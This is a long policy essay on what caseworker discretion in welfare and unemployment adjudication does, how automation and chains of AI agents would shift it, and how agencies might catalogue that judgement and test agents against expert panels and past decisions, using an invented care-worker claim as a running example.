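# What is lost when caseworker discretion moves into chains of AI agents

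## Casework, discretion and chains of AI agents

Caseworkers are the welfare agency officials who handle individual claims and deal with the people making them. In US unemployment insurance, which pays a temporary income to people who have lost a job, they are called adjudicators. Caseworkers apply rules, but the rules rarely cover everything in a claimant's situation. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis defined discretion in 1969 as a public officer's freedom, within the limits of the office's authority, to choose between different "courses of action and inaction", a definition that Goldsmith and Yang (2025) take up in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*. Under this definition, a caseworker who doesn't phone an employer a second time is also exercising discretion.

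Agencies have been handing parts of casework to computers for decades, and language models let them hand over more. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, reading files and using software tools. An agency can chain several agents together so that each works from the previous one's output. The chain could process a claim from application to decision letter without a caseworker opening the file.

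### One claim in an ordinary office

An unemployment claim in the United States begins when a person tells the state agency how and why a job ended. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes what follows. An adjudicator checks whether the claimant earned enough during a set period and whether the job ended through no fault of the claimant. The agency also notifies the employer, who can dispute the claimant's account. If the two accounts differ, the adjudicator has to find out more, which can take weeks. Either side can appeal the decision to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes over agency decisions. When all goes smoothly, the first payment arrives two to three weeks after filing.

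An unemployment claim needs hardly any judgement when nobody disputes the layoff, but it needs more when the worker resigned or was dismissed. According to a question-and-answer sheet for claimants in the Kansas Legislature's records, Kansas sends both kinds of claim to adjudication and suspends them while agency staff resolve conflicting or missing information.

Most of the adjudicator's choices fall in that stretch. She decides what to ask, and whether to accept a one-line reply from the employer or call for more. If the claimant has no documents, she can take his word, tell him what sort of document would help, or just note that he supplied none. State law lets people who quit for certain reasons collect benefits, and she has to decide whether his reason qualifies. She also chooses whether the written explanation sets out the facts that decided the matter or just cites a section number.

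Each quarter, the US Department of Labor audits this work by drawing 60 to 100 determinations at random from each state. It takes points off for inadequate fact-finding, misapplied law and weak reasoning in the explanation. A determination needs 95 points out of 100 to pass, and a state performs acceptably if three quarters of its sample passes. Ho and colleagues calculate that states met that standard 52% of the time between 2010 and 2019, so the human baseline is low. The work is also hard to learn. Official training takes six to eight weeks, but in a study of California's agency by Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, one employee still called himself "the new guy" after seventeen years.

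### Who makes the policy

Michael Lipsky, a political scientist, gave the standard account of such work in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He uses the term for public services whose frontline staff shape policy through their decisions on individual cases, such as welfare offices, schools and police forces. He argues, roughly, that the rules can't settle every case because they are ambiguous, complicated and sometimes contradictory. Frontline staff also have more cases than time, and their managers can't watch each decision. Staff therefore develop routines for sorting people and managing their workload, and together those routines are the policy the public experiences. For example, a legislature may write that a worker who quits needs "good cause", but the policy on quitting over unsafe staffing is whatever the state's adjudicators usually do with such claims.

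A caseworker's routine may be a sensible shortcut or a prejudice, and Lipsky was describing how people cope with an impossible job as much as how they serve their clients. Discretion also weakens accountability. As Goldsmith and Yang explain, the more closely officials tailor decisions to circumstances, the harder it becomes for an auditor to hold those decisions to a common standard. Tight rules have drawbacks too. Goldsmith and Yang give the example of mandatory arrest policies, which make police action more predictable even where the arrest does harm.

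*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how computers change casework and distinguishes three levels of bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official deals with the claimant and decides the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, an official still handles the case, but works through software that prompts the questions and computes much of the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides cases, and the remaining staff build and run the system or handle questions and complaints from the public. One of the paper's examples is the Dutch agency for student grants.

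On this account, automation moves choices from the caseworker to the people who turn the law into software. Suppose a designer has to decide what the program does when the "reason for leaving" field is empty. An adjudicator would have decided that for one claimant, perhaps after a phone call, but the designer decides it for everyone and very likely regards it as a technical detail. Bovens and Zouridis saw a constitutional problem here, because the usual checks on officials were not made for people who write software.

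Other researchers think computers can strengthen frontline judgement by giving staff better information. Goldsmith and Yang review this dispute and find evidence on both sides, with the effect depending heavily on the task. They cite Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who studied how Dutch authorities allocated subsidies and found that the monitoring software recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion went into them. If an agency planning to automate has records like these, it can see its past outcomes but not which of them were judgement calls.

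### Four kinds of automation

"Automation" covers systems that work in quite different ways, and the differences matter for where the choices end up.

The oldest kind is fixed rules. Programmers write the conditions for a benefit into software, and the same facts always produce the same result. California uses automatic determinations for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Ho and colleagues report that by May 2024, 48 states could decide Medicaid applications in real time, and in 28 of them the process was mostly automated.

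Scripted bots, known in the trade as robotic process automation, copy data much as a clerk would. For example, a bot can take the reason a job ended from an employer's reply and enter it in the benefits system. Results have been mixed. After Connecticut introduced a bot in 2021 to sort food assistance renewals for its eligibility workers, the average time to a decision went up. Officials attributed this partly to poor training, which left workers distrustful of the bot and redoing its work. In one of the agencies that tried such bots, some staff thought the bot's notes flagging cases for individual review came from a colleague who was shirking.

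Predictive scores come from statistical models that learn from past cases how a new one is likely to turn out. During the pandemic, Wisconsin had a backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims and worked with Google on a model that gave held-up applications a "confidence score". The tool could lift a hold, which granted the benefit, or leave the claim for staff, but it could not refuse anyone. The head of the state's unemployment division said the AI had learned the eligibility rules from four million claims decided by people, and that "it made no mistakes". The state's Legislative Audit Bureau reported projected weekly error rates of 5.5% to 26.8% over six months, and found that the agency had no adequate procedure for monitoring accuracy after the initial tests. It is unclear whether people would have done better, because the federal audit found fault with 29% to 33% of determinations but also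 counts bad explanations as faults.

The newest systems are AI agents, and the closest example in benefits work comes from a health plan in California. *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* (Kreidler, 2026) describes a program named Angelica that phones members of Kern Family Health Care when their Medicaid coverage is due for renewal. When one member, an office cleaner, had an appointment that clashed with work, the program rescheduled it in a conversation in Spanish. Kern has spent about $370,000 on the software and says it would otherwise need 40 full-time staff. County officials still approve the renewals.

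Fixed rules, bots and scores use a method that was settled before the claimant turns up. A programmer wrote the rule or script, and a score's method comes from past decisions and the cut-off the agency chose. An agent may start with only an instruction in ordinary language, such as "establish why the claimant left and collect the evidence that bears on it". That instruction doesn't list the files to open or define how much evidence is enough, so the model has to settle both as it goes. If a claimant mentions a staff rota, the agent may request a copy or carry on without one, and either way it has taken one of several courses open to it. This would be discretion by Davis's definition, except that no public officer exercises it.

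Matthew Young, Justin Bullock and Jesse Lecy named this "artificial discretion" in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019). They use the term for AI that supports or takes over choices that would otherwise fall to an official's judgement. They were writing before agents built on language models, and their term also covers predictive tools, but it fits agents best. It applies because the outcome depends on a choice that neither the law nor the designer made in advance. It needn't imply that the software understands the claimant, and it doesn't give the software any legal authority.

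AI agents complicate Bovens and Zouridis's account. In the system-level bureaucracy they described, an inspector could, at least in principle, read the code and find the designer's choice about how to handle an empty field. An agent's designer may have written only "ask for missing information where appropriate". How the agent then handles the field depends on the wording of the file and on the model's habits, which come largely from training at a company outside the agency. The choice has moved partly outside the agency and partly back into the individual case, but no official makes it there.

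Goldsmith and Yang are more hopeful, arguing that generative AI (systems that produce text and other content) may make official judgement better informed and easier to trace, because a person can question the model, refine the request and interpret the reply. That seems plausible in the case they have in mind, where an official uses the model directly. In a chain of agents, an agent's output goes next to another agent, so more evidence is needed to apply their argument there.

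### What agencies run in late 2026

Ho and colleagues sort American states' experiments with AI into three waves, beginning with fraud detection. Michigan's notorious system accused about 40,000 people of fraud and was nearly always wrong. California stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a vendor's tool had marked as possibly fraudulent, and 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate.

States then adopted chatbots, and nearly three quarters had one by mid-2020. Most were simple menus of prepared answers, but Indiana's responds to a user's own circumstances. When Ho and colleagues asked it about a worker with $7,000 in earnings, $3,000 of it in one quarter, the chatbot explained the earnings rule incorrectly and said the worker met the first two requirements. The Department of Labor reserves such advice for civil servants hired on merit.

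AI comes closest to the caseworker's judgement in the third wave, adjudication assistance. Nevada uses generative AI to gather data on a claim and recommend an outcome for a staff member to consider, and officials there stress that people review every decision. How effective that review is depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A former deputy director at the Department of Labor found it "a little bit concerning" that staff under pressure to clear a backlog might only have to tick a box.

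Most of what agencies have described since then also assists staff. Adjudicators in Ohio used to work from a 470-page policy manual alongside the state's statutes and administrative rules. StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026) reports that the agency used generative AI to produce a plain-language version. By the agency's account, this cut research time by about 30%, while staff remain responsible for final decisions. The projected reduction in claim processing time is about 5%. The tool still affects discretion a little, because adjudicators who read the simplified text depend on what it kept from the original.

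At a panel held by The Century Foundation, a think tank, in June 2025, a New Hampshire official described eight uses of AI that the state was planning in unemployment insurance. One was an adjudication assistant, then in testing, that collects more accurate information at the start of a claim. Another panellist, Amy Perez of Stanford's RegLab, said a well-designed assistant might help an adjudicator by laying out a timeline of events, flagging conflicting information, citing the relevant law and linking to the documents.

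Food assistance is moving the same way, partly because a new federal law will make states with high error rates pay a share of the benefits. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible problems in cases, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Pennsylvania has a tool that checks documents as claimants upload them, so that bad uploads don't reach a caseworker. Nava, the company that built it, had six weeks to help the state set it up, according to Civic Tech Chat's *Six Weeks to Launch*.

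Fewer tools make the decision themselves. The automatic Medicaid determinations do, and Wisconsin's model did whenever it lifted a hold. Kansas may also have such a tool, but the evidence is thin. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), drawing on the news site Route Fifty, lists "auto-adjudication" among the tasks machines now handle at the Kansas Department of Labor. It doesn't specify which claims are decided this way, or whether AI or ordinary fixed rules decide them. Two months later, StateTech's *How Kansas Used AI, Cloud and Data to Modernize Constituent Services* (2026) listed the department's uses of AI as chatbots, transcription and help with writing software, and didn't mention adjudication.

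The Kansas Department of Labor aims for 20 to 25 adjudicators in normal times and at least 35 in a downturn, according to its staffing plan for 2026, which does not mention automatic adjudication. Most likely, software clears some simple claims and people decide the disputed ones, but this is a guess. Kansas is weak evidence for any claim that AI has taken over adjudication.

Full chains of agents appear to be rare. None of the deployments above has one agent pass a claim to another for a decision, and this report contains no confirmed case of an agency running several agents in sequence. But Ho and colleagues found little systematic documentation of what states are doing with AI, so an agency could be running a chain without much public trace. The separate pieces already exist in some form, and joining them would be a smaller step than building any of them was. Software talks to claimants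 in California, checks documents in Pennsylvania, and gathers data and recommends outcomes in Nevada.

### An invented claim

The following case is invented, and so is the system that handles it.

A care worker in a residential home works hours that change from week to week. She tells her manager, once in person and twice by text, that night shifts have too few staff to keep residents safe. Nothing changes. She resigns with a short message saying she can't go on like this, and claims unemployment benefit. Her employer writes "resigned, personal reasons" on the agency's form.

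Both of the usual questions are hard to answer in her case. Her hours were irregular, so no single payslip shows whether she earned enough. She also quit, which normally rules out benefit. Many US states make an exception for people who leave over unsafe conditions, usually provided they first raised the problem and gave the employer a chance to fix it. Her text messages could show that she did, if somebody asks for them. Her resignation message, read alone, fits the employer's version about as well as hers.

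Five agents handle the claim in order.

| Agent | What it works from | What its instructions leave open | What it passes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | The claimant's form and her answers in a chat | Which follow-up questions to ask | A summary of the claim |
| Evidence | The intake summary, wage records and the employer's reply | What else to request, and when to stop looking | Selected documents and a summary of the facts |
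| Eligibility | The evidence agent's file, the law and the policy manual | Whether her reason for leaving counts as good cause | A proposed decision with reasons |
| Checking | The proposed decision and its reasons | Whether to approve it, return it or refer it to a person | An approved decision |
| Decision letter | The approved decision | Which facts and reasons to explain, and how plainly | The notice that the claimant receives |

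A handoff is any point at which an agent passes on the case or a summary of it. In an ordinary office, one adjudicator might have done nearly all of this work, and could have asked the care worker another question after reading the employer's form. In the chain, only the intake agent talks to her, and it does so before the evidence agent has opened the employer's reply. No official sees the claim unless an agent escalates it, which means sending it out of the automated process to a person with authority to decide.

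## Finding out what caseworkers' judgement does before replacing it

The designer of the five-agent chain knows which choices its instructions leave open. An adjudicator handling the care worker's claim makes many more, and she records few of them in the case file. If the agency automates before looking for these choices, the staff who made them may have left. It therefore needs to list what its caseworkers use their judgement for while they are still doing the work.

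### Six uses of discretion

Hupe (2013) explored how lawyers and other scholars use the word "discretion" in *Dimensions of Discretion* and found that the concept has many sides. An agency planning to automate can sort the uses of discretion by what each does for a case.

The most familiar use of caseworkers' judgement is interpreting a vague standard, such as "good cause" for quitting a job. Caseworkers also choose which facts to pursue. The law specifies which facts matter, but hardly ever how hard an official has to look for them.

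Caseworkers' judgement about timing is easier to overlook. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, studied job placement in Denmark. The law there requires at least four meetings a year with each unemployed person, but it doesn't set when to ask for a medical record or end an internship that is going badly. One caseworker described wondering whether a client who came home exhausted from an internship should try another fortnight.

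Caseworkers sometimes depart from a rule. One of the Danish interviewees had a client who had used cannabis heavily for years. Her cannabis use did not excuse her from the duties of a "job-ready" person, such as applying for two jobs a week, but the caseworker registered her as on sick leave anyway so that she could start treatment. The caseworker thought that otherwise the client would either never get to treatment or miss her appointments at the job centre and face a sanction. Flügge and colleagues present this as bending the rules within the flexibility of the law, though an auditor might judge it more harshly.

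Caseworkers also help people present their case. Someone who left a job over safety may talk mainly about the row with her manager and never mention her text messages, because she doesn't know they matter. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two views of a welfare encounter, as a transaction with a yes-or-no answer and as a meeting that also involves explaining and solving problems. Helping people present their case belongs to the second view, and a process chart is likely to leave it out.

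The last use of judgement is rationing time. Some Danish caseworkers are responsible for up to 50 people, so spending an hour on one person's medical record leaves less time for the others. Agents probably change this use more than any other, because running an agent for longer costs little and a chain could spend an hour on every file. But somebody still has to ration the limited hours of the staff who take escalated cases.

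A single phone call to an employer can serve several of these purposes, so the list should have a line for each choice and will be longer than a list of tasks.

### Drawing up the list

The obvious method is to bring caseworkers together and ask them. Flügge and colleagues did this at a workshop with 35 to 40 caseworkers, nine or ten of whom had worked in job centres. The participants discussed an invented client, a 40-year-old with arthritis and early signs of depression, and voted on whether an algorithm should make, advise on, or have no part in each of four decisions. Requesting medical documentation seemed simple, and nine voted to let an algorithm decide, 14 to let it advise, and nobody to exclude it. One participant would have let an algorithm decide whether to move the client to a less demanding internship, while seven wanted no algorithm involved.

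The "simple" decision proved harder when the researchers interviewed job-centre staff about real clients and sat in on meetings. A client may take the request as a sign of distrust, and the caseworker will need the client's trust later. Someone about to leave a psychiatric hospital may not have a settled diagnosis to document. If a person lost a job after quarrelling with the boss, the medical record may be irrelevant. The study was small, and most of the voters came from other services, but its lesson about method seems sound, which is that people make their own work sound simpler when they discuss it in the abstract.

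It is better to start by having an observer shadow adjudicators as they work through live claims, some routine and some disputed, and note every point at which they could lawfully have done something else, including stopping. An adjudicator who is asked why she did something will often just cite a section of the rules. It's more useful to ask her, right after she acts, what would have made her do the opposite.

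Some agencies already have software that recommends an outcome, and their logs of overridden recommendations are another source. A low override rate doesn't prove that overrides don't matter, because caseworkers may have to ration them. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can override a default only a limited number of times, because places are scarce and managers notice overrides.

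Suppose she has one override left and two cases to go. An override gains nothing in half of all cases and an average of 6 units of welfare in the other half. Saving the override for the last case has an expected gain of 3 units, so she should use it now only if it would gain at least 3. With more cases and more overrides, she still compares the gain from using an override now with what she would expect to lose later by having one fewer.

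If the gain from every override doubles, the caseworker's threshold for overriding also doubles, so she overrides exactly as often as before. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad family of distributions. Her override rate depends on how the gains are distributed. If most are modest and a few are enormous, her best policy is to wait for the enormous ones. An agency therefore can't tell from the rate alone how much good the overrides do, and a caseworker who rarely overrides may be saving her overrides for emergencies.

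The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St Louis. Overrides in favour of a type of housing rose when places in it had just come free, and overrides overall peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Staffing and intake schedules could also explain these peaks. Anyone reading a log of overrides should check it against vacancy figures and the calendar.

Staff will be least willing to show their private tools and workarounds, such as a personal spreadsheet or a note of what to type in a field to get a sensible result. In *Displacement as Regulation*, Raso (2017) studied caseworkers using new case management software in Ontario Works, a Canadian social assistance programme. The software could have reduced them to data entry clerks, but they learned to enter clients' details in ways that produced decisions closer to their own reading of the client's needs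 and the law. Their colleagues knew about this, but managers, auditors and benefit recipients could not see it. *Living in Algorithmic Governance*, a dissertation based on interviews in Ontario, also describes caseworkers' "unofficial" methods of getting round rigid software.

Staff who expect punishment for such methods will keep quiet about them, so the agency has to promise beforehand that it won't discipline anyone for what it learns. The workarounds can also make case files inaccurate. If a caseworker adjusted an entry to reach a result she thought fair, the file describes a claimant who fitted the rule, although the real one didn't. A developer may then train a model on that file or use it as the right answer in a test.

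For each choice, the agency should write down which use of discretion it is, what prompts it, what happens to the claimant if nobody makes it, and whether the information behind it is in the file or only in the adjudicator's head. Finally, the agency can give the same sample of files to several adjudicators who can't see each other's decisions. If they agree, they may be following an unwritten rule that the agency could write down. If they disagree, the agency has to work out whether the judgement is hard or the outcome just depends on who gets the file.

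### Evidence that judgement adds something

The best quantitative evidence also comes from St Louis. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) uses records of households that first entered homelessness services between 2007 and 2014, when no formula set priorities and caseworkers relied more on their own judgement. It concentrates on emergency shelter and on transitional housing, which is more intensive and generally does more to keep people from becoming homeless again.

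Nobody had labelled the discretionary decisions, so the researchers had to infer them. They trained decision trees, at most four levels deep, that used facts such as age, income and calls to a hotline to predict which service a household would get. The trees stand in for a caseworker's rules of thumb. One rule gave transitional housing to households with a male head on $666.50 a month or less, if he was under 23 or had called the hotline before. The researchers counted a decision as discretionary when the caseworker's choice differed from the tree's prediction, which happened in 3,065 of 12,546 cases, or about a quarter.

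Caseworkers were fairly consistent even where they departed from a simple rule. Given one household that received transitional housing and one that did not, the short decision tree ranked the recipient higher 87% of the time, and a much more complex model did so 94% of the time. For emergency shelter, the figures were 76% and 95%.

The researchers then estimated how much transitional housing, compared with shelter, would cut each household's chance of returning to homelessness. Caseworkers had given transitional housing to 688 households that the tree would have sent to shelter. The researchers compared this group's average estimated gain with that of 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from everyone the tree would have sent to shelter. The caseworkers' group had a larger gain, well outside the range of the random groups. Caseworkers also sent 749 households to shelter that the tree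 would have given transitional housing. Those households' estimated loss was about what random selection would have produced.

Exceptions in both directions mainly involved households that scored as less vulnerable. Whether that is desirable depends on the service's purpose. Federal guidelines often call for caseworkers to put the most vulnerable first, while funders judge agencies by how many households get out of homelessness. A caseworker can increase that number at the expense of the most vulnerable households.

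The study is weaker support for human caseworkers than it first appears, because the researchers estimated the gains from facts on file. So the caseworkers were acting on patterns that a computer could also find, as the complex model's accuracy suggests. The method can't measure the value of what a caseworker learned in conversation and never recorded, which is what a chain of agents is most likely to lose. The result does count against replacing staff with a short set of rules, but a language model wouldn't necessarily do better than the rules. In *Beyond Automation*, Pokharel (2025) reports that rankings of homeless households by models such as Llama 3 varied widely from run to run.

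### Evidence that judgement does harm

Some of the clearest evidence of bias comes from Florida's welfare-to-work programme, where case managers decided whether to stop a family's payments when a parent missed a required activity. Under a detailed procedure, the case manager tried to phone the parent, posted a notice within two working days and allowed ten days for a reply. If the parent replied, the case manager had to decide whether she had "good cause". *Sanctions and Welfare Reform* (Fording, Schram and Soss, 2008) reports an online survey that asked case managers to judge invented cases whose details varied at random.

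In one case, a mother of two skipped a job interview because she had heard that a better job might open up the next month. The mother was named Emily O'Brien for some case managers and Lakisha Williams for others, and in some versions she had been sanctioned before.

| Version of the case | Predicted chance of a sanction, white-sounding name | Predicted chance of a sanction, Black-sounding name |
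| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier sanction | 67% | 66% |
| Earlier sanction | 75% | 97% |

In one case, the name made no difference until the file contained something discreditable. In another, most of the gap came from the name alone. A mother had missed a week's work placement because she no longer trusted the person looking after her child. With one child, the predicted chance of a sanction was 14% for Emily O'Brien and 39% for Sonya Perez. When the mother had four children and was pregnant, it rose to 21% and 47%.

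The survey's exact percentages are uncertain because fewer than 100 case managers contributed to each analysis, and no real family lost money. The researchers therefore also examined state records of single mothers who came back to the programme for a second spell. Compared with white mothers who had no earlier sanction, Black mothers had a 15% higher rate of sanction if they had no earlier sanction and a 29% higher rate if they had one. For white mothers, an earlier sanction made no reliable difference. These gaps are far smaller than the widest one in the survey, but they concern actual payments. A separate analysis found no reliable difference between Hispanic and white mothers. *Deciding to discipline* (Schram, Soss and colleagues, 2009) therefore calls the results for Latinas mixed and those for Black clients consistent.

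A more diverse staff would not have solved the problem, because white case managers were no more likely than their colleagues to sanction minority clients. According to a research brief published by The Society Pages, race-neutral rules and commitments to equal treatment would not have solved it either. In *Race and the Local Politics of Punishment*, Fording, Soss and Schram (2011) found that the effect of race varied with local politics and with how much control a state gave to local officials. An agency that finds no bias in one office should therefore still check the others.

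Outcomes also depend on who gets the file. The estimates from the Florida survey imply that, for the same case, the odds of a case manager with more than two years' experience imposing a sanction were about a fifth of a newer colleague's. Considine and colleagues cite research describing welfare-to-work as many programmes in one, because what it involves varies with the client and the adviser she sees. An unemployment agency cannot learn from these findings how much its own adjudicators differ, so it has good reason to have several of them decide the same files.

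Published error rates can't fill that gap, because they mix procedural faults with wrong outcomes. The US government's measure for refused or ended food assistance, the Case and Procedural Error Rate, includes faults such as an inadequate notice. An ineligible person who received an inadequate notice adds to the rate, so it is not the share of people wrongly denied assistance. The federal audit of unemployment determinations has the same drawback. To learn how often its staff reach the wrong result, an agency has to count wrong outcomes separately from procedural faults.

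### Whether digital tools curtail discretion or enable it

Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, named the two sides of the dispute over how computers affect frontline judgement. The curtailment thesis is that technology reduces or abolishes frontline workers' discretion, and the enablement thesis is that it gives them new resources to act with.

Considine and colleagues describe one way that curtailment happens. Managers can open a client's record at any time, so staff know they may be watched and keep closer to the rules. The Ontario caseworkers are at least partly a counterexample, because they became expert at steering software that was supposed to narrow their role.

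In *Digital Discretion* (2018), Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017 and concluded that the scope of street-level bureaucracy was shrinking, which is closer to the curtailment view. They also suggested that digital tools can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. The Florida and Danish studies fit this rather well. A tool that ignored the claimant's name would have made Florida's sanctions fairer, and one that requested medical records automatically could have made a Danish caseworker lose her client's trust.

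Later researchers have mostly studied how the tools affect discretion. Northcott's (2025) review lists several mechanisms. Technology can remove face-to-face meetings, standardise processes and strengthen monitoring from above, all of which seem to curtail discretion. It can also increase exchanges of information and support decisions, which may help staff. In a study by Paraciani and Rizza (2025), digital systems gave frontline workers more information for assessing people's situations, but the workers made only partial use of the tool and preferred their traditional dealings with clients.

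Separating the different uses of discretion eases much of the dispute. The same system can make it riskier for a caseworker to depart from a rule and easier for her to find a wage record. But nearly all of this evidence comes from offices where a caseworker still uses the system and can ignore it or type something different into it. Considine and colleagues describe an Australian plan for online employment services that removes the caseworker for most jobseekers. Software would add demerit points when a person failed to show that she had kept to her job plan, and would trigger a sanction at a set threshold. A chain of agents may likewise have no caseworker for the technology to help, and nobody to work around it when it gets a case wrong.

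### The list for the care worker's claim

The table fills in the list for the invented claim, as an agency might after shadowing its adjudicators. The last column is there because the agency may want people to stop making some of these choices.

| Use of discretion | The adjudicator's choice | Where it falls in the chain | How it goes wrong with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpreting a standard | Whether too few staff at night counts as unsafe conditions, and so as good cause | Eligibility agent | Two adjudicators draw the line in different places |
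| Choosing facts to pursue | Whether to ask for her texts to the manager and the staff rota | Split between the intake and evidence agents | A busy adjudicator accepts "personal reasons" and stops |
| Timing | Whether to wait for the rota or decide now | Evidence agent, when it stops looking | The file sits for weeks while she has no income |
| Departing from a rule | Whether to accept bank records of her irregular pay if office practice calls for payslips | No agent's instructions mention it | Only claimants who seem sympathetic get the exception |
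| Helping her present the case | Whether to tell her that proof she complained matters more than her resignation message | Intake agent, before it knows what the employer will say | Help goes to the confident and persistent |
| Rationing time | Whether her claim is worth a phone call with others waiting | The designer, who limits how long agents search and how many claims reach staff | The call depends on how busy the week is |

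An adjudicator would probably deal with both the facts and the help in one phone call to the care worker. The chain can't, because only its intake agent talks to her. The designer could fix this by letting the evidence agent contact her, but would first have to know that adjudicators make such phone calls.

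## Testing agents on cases that need judgement

Once the agency has the care worker's wage records, there is one right answer to whether she earned enough to qualify, so the agency can test an agent on that question by marking its answers right or wrong. It is harder to test an agent on whether too few staff at night counts as an unsafe condition, because two careful adjudicators could read the same file and lawfully reach opposite results.

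An agency can still test an agent on open cases like this. Even when several decisions are acceptable, others are wrong, such as one that relies on a text message nobody sent. The agency can also check whether the agent gives the same result when given the same file twice, and whether it detects missing evidence. To test anything else, the agency needs something to compare the agent's decisions with.

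### What ready-made tests leave out

The cheapest way to test agents would be with a benchmark, a published set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing AI systems. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for a benchmark that a public agency could rely on. The criteria require it to test whole processes in which later tasks depend on earlier ones, use realistic tasks, cover work that public agencies do, and report cost and fairness as well as success rates. The researchers had a language model sort about 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks by these criteria. They first refined the model's instructions by checking its labels against their own for a sample of 54 papers.

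No benchmark met every criterion. Only 1.9% of the papers reported a measure of fairness, and 20.7% reported cost. Eight benchmarks tested a whole process specific to the public sector, but they covered judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, not welfare benefits. The model was stricter than the researchers about what counts as public-sector work, so it may have missed a few benchmarks, but fairness reporting is so rare that any of those is unlikely to meet every criterion. The criteria also omit robustness, because papers define it in too many ways. Even a benchmark that met them all might therefore not show whether an agent decides the same case the same way twice.

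A published answer key can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules to cases. In one set of tax problems, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million and rejected it. Correcting the scorer raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 for three models. Another benchmark asked an agent to tell managers whether their equipment budgets were sufficient. A reply with the verdicts reversed still earned full marks if the totals were right. Those tasks had right answers, but Xiao and Cai point out that a policy that leaves room for discretion may support several decisions. A key with a single answer will mark some of them wrong.

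### Choosing a yardstick

An agency that builds its own test can compare an agent's decisions with official scores, caseworkers' past decisions, an expert panel's judgements or what later happened to claimants.

Official scores offer a quick way to test agents. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that over a thousand North American communities have used to score how vulnerable a homeless household is. Critics argue that it is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complex needs. A score like this also reflects a policy choice. Homelessness services put the most vulnerable first, while medical triage often favours the patient who would gain most, so an agent might do badly against the score only because it followed the other principle. Unemployment insurance has no score for need. The nearest equivalent is the federal audit's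 100-point scale, which relies on an auditor's judgement for the open questions.

Past decisions are plentiful and show what an office actually does, including what it does badly. An agent that matched Florida's case managers perfectly would have treated Black mothers with an earlier sanction the same way they did. Such records also contain a lot of chance. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared pairs of similar cases and found that most judges decided both the same way only 60% to 80% of the time. Which judge heard a case also strongly affected whether a defendant got a personal bond, a form of release that needs no cash up front. The judges may have noticed differences that were missing from the data. Either way, no agent could match such a record completely. If the agency has had several adjudicators decide the same files, it can use their rate of agreement as the standard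 for the agent.

Adjudicators on an expert panel can decide the same file independently and mark more than one decision as acceptable. The panel's verdict still depends on who sits on it, as *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier research on reviewers and graders. The panel also sees only the written file, so it can't show what a phone call would have revealed.

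The agency should keep the spread of the panel's answers as well as the average. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that on a set of legal questions, three models' answers were 20 to 24 percentage points away from the average human answer, about the same distance as a typical person's (21 to 23 points).

Language models may be inconsistent graders, which is a risk if an agency uses them to avoid the expense of a panel. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models that marked the same items repeatedly were consistent with themselves 86% of the time, and different models often disagreed. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, warns against simply replacing human graders with models. It also found almost no correlation (0.08) between how thorough an answer's reasoning was and whether it predicted the court's decision, so a test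 needs separate marks for reasons and results.

Claimants' outcomes seem the most natural measure for testing agents, though they are hard to use because past decisions helped to produce them. Suppose a child welfare agency wants to know which children would come to harm if it did nothing. Its records show few later problems in some of the families it helped, perhaps because the help worked. A model trained on those records will rate similar families as low risk. The agency wants E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help for families with characteristics X, but the raw records give it E[Y | X], the expected outcome after whatever the agency actually did.

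*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes one remedy, learning only from families who got no help. This works if, among families with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to help had nothing to do with how they would have fared without it. That assumption fails if a caseworker acted on something she heard on the phone and never wrote down. An agency also shouldn't expect an AI tool to spot the problem. When Zhang and Coston asked five of the newest models to write such an analysis without a hint, 23% of the child welfare attempts and 2% of the healthcare ones dealt with it. With full instructions, nearly all did.

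A randomised trial avoids the problem. In Switzerland, officials entered refugee cases into a placement tool that randomly assigned them to one of two groups. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports that the matching increased employment. Employment is an aim of refugee placement, but a benefit decision is meant to follow the law, and a claimant who finds work soon after a refusal may still have been entitled to the money.

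For the care worker's claim, the best main test is probably whether the agent's decision falls within the range that a panel accepts. Comparing the agent's decisions with past ones can then show where it departs from office practice. Appeal results can add evidence later, but only about people who appeal.

### Ranking homeless households in St Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared language models' answers with official scores, caseworkers' decisions and the same models' earlier answers. They used assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people from 2021 to 2024. Some of the same researchers had found in older St Louis records that when caseworkers made exceptions, they steered transitional housing towards households likely to gain more from it.

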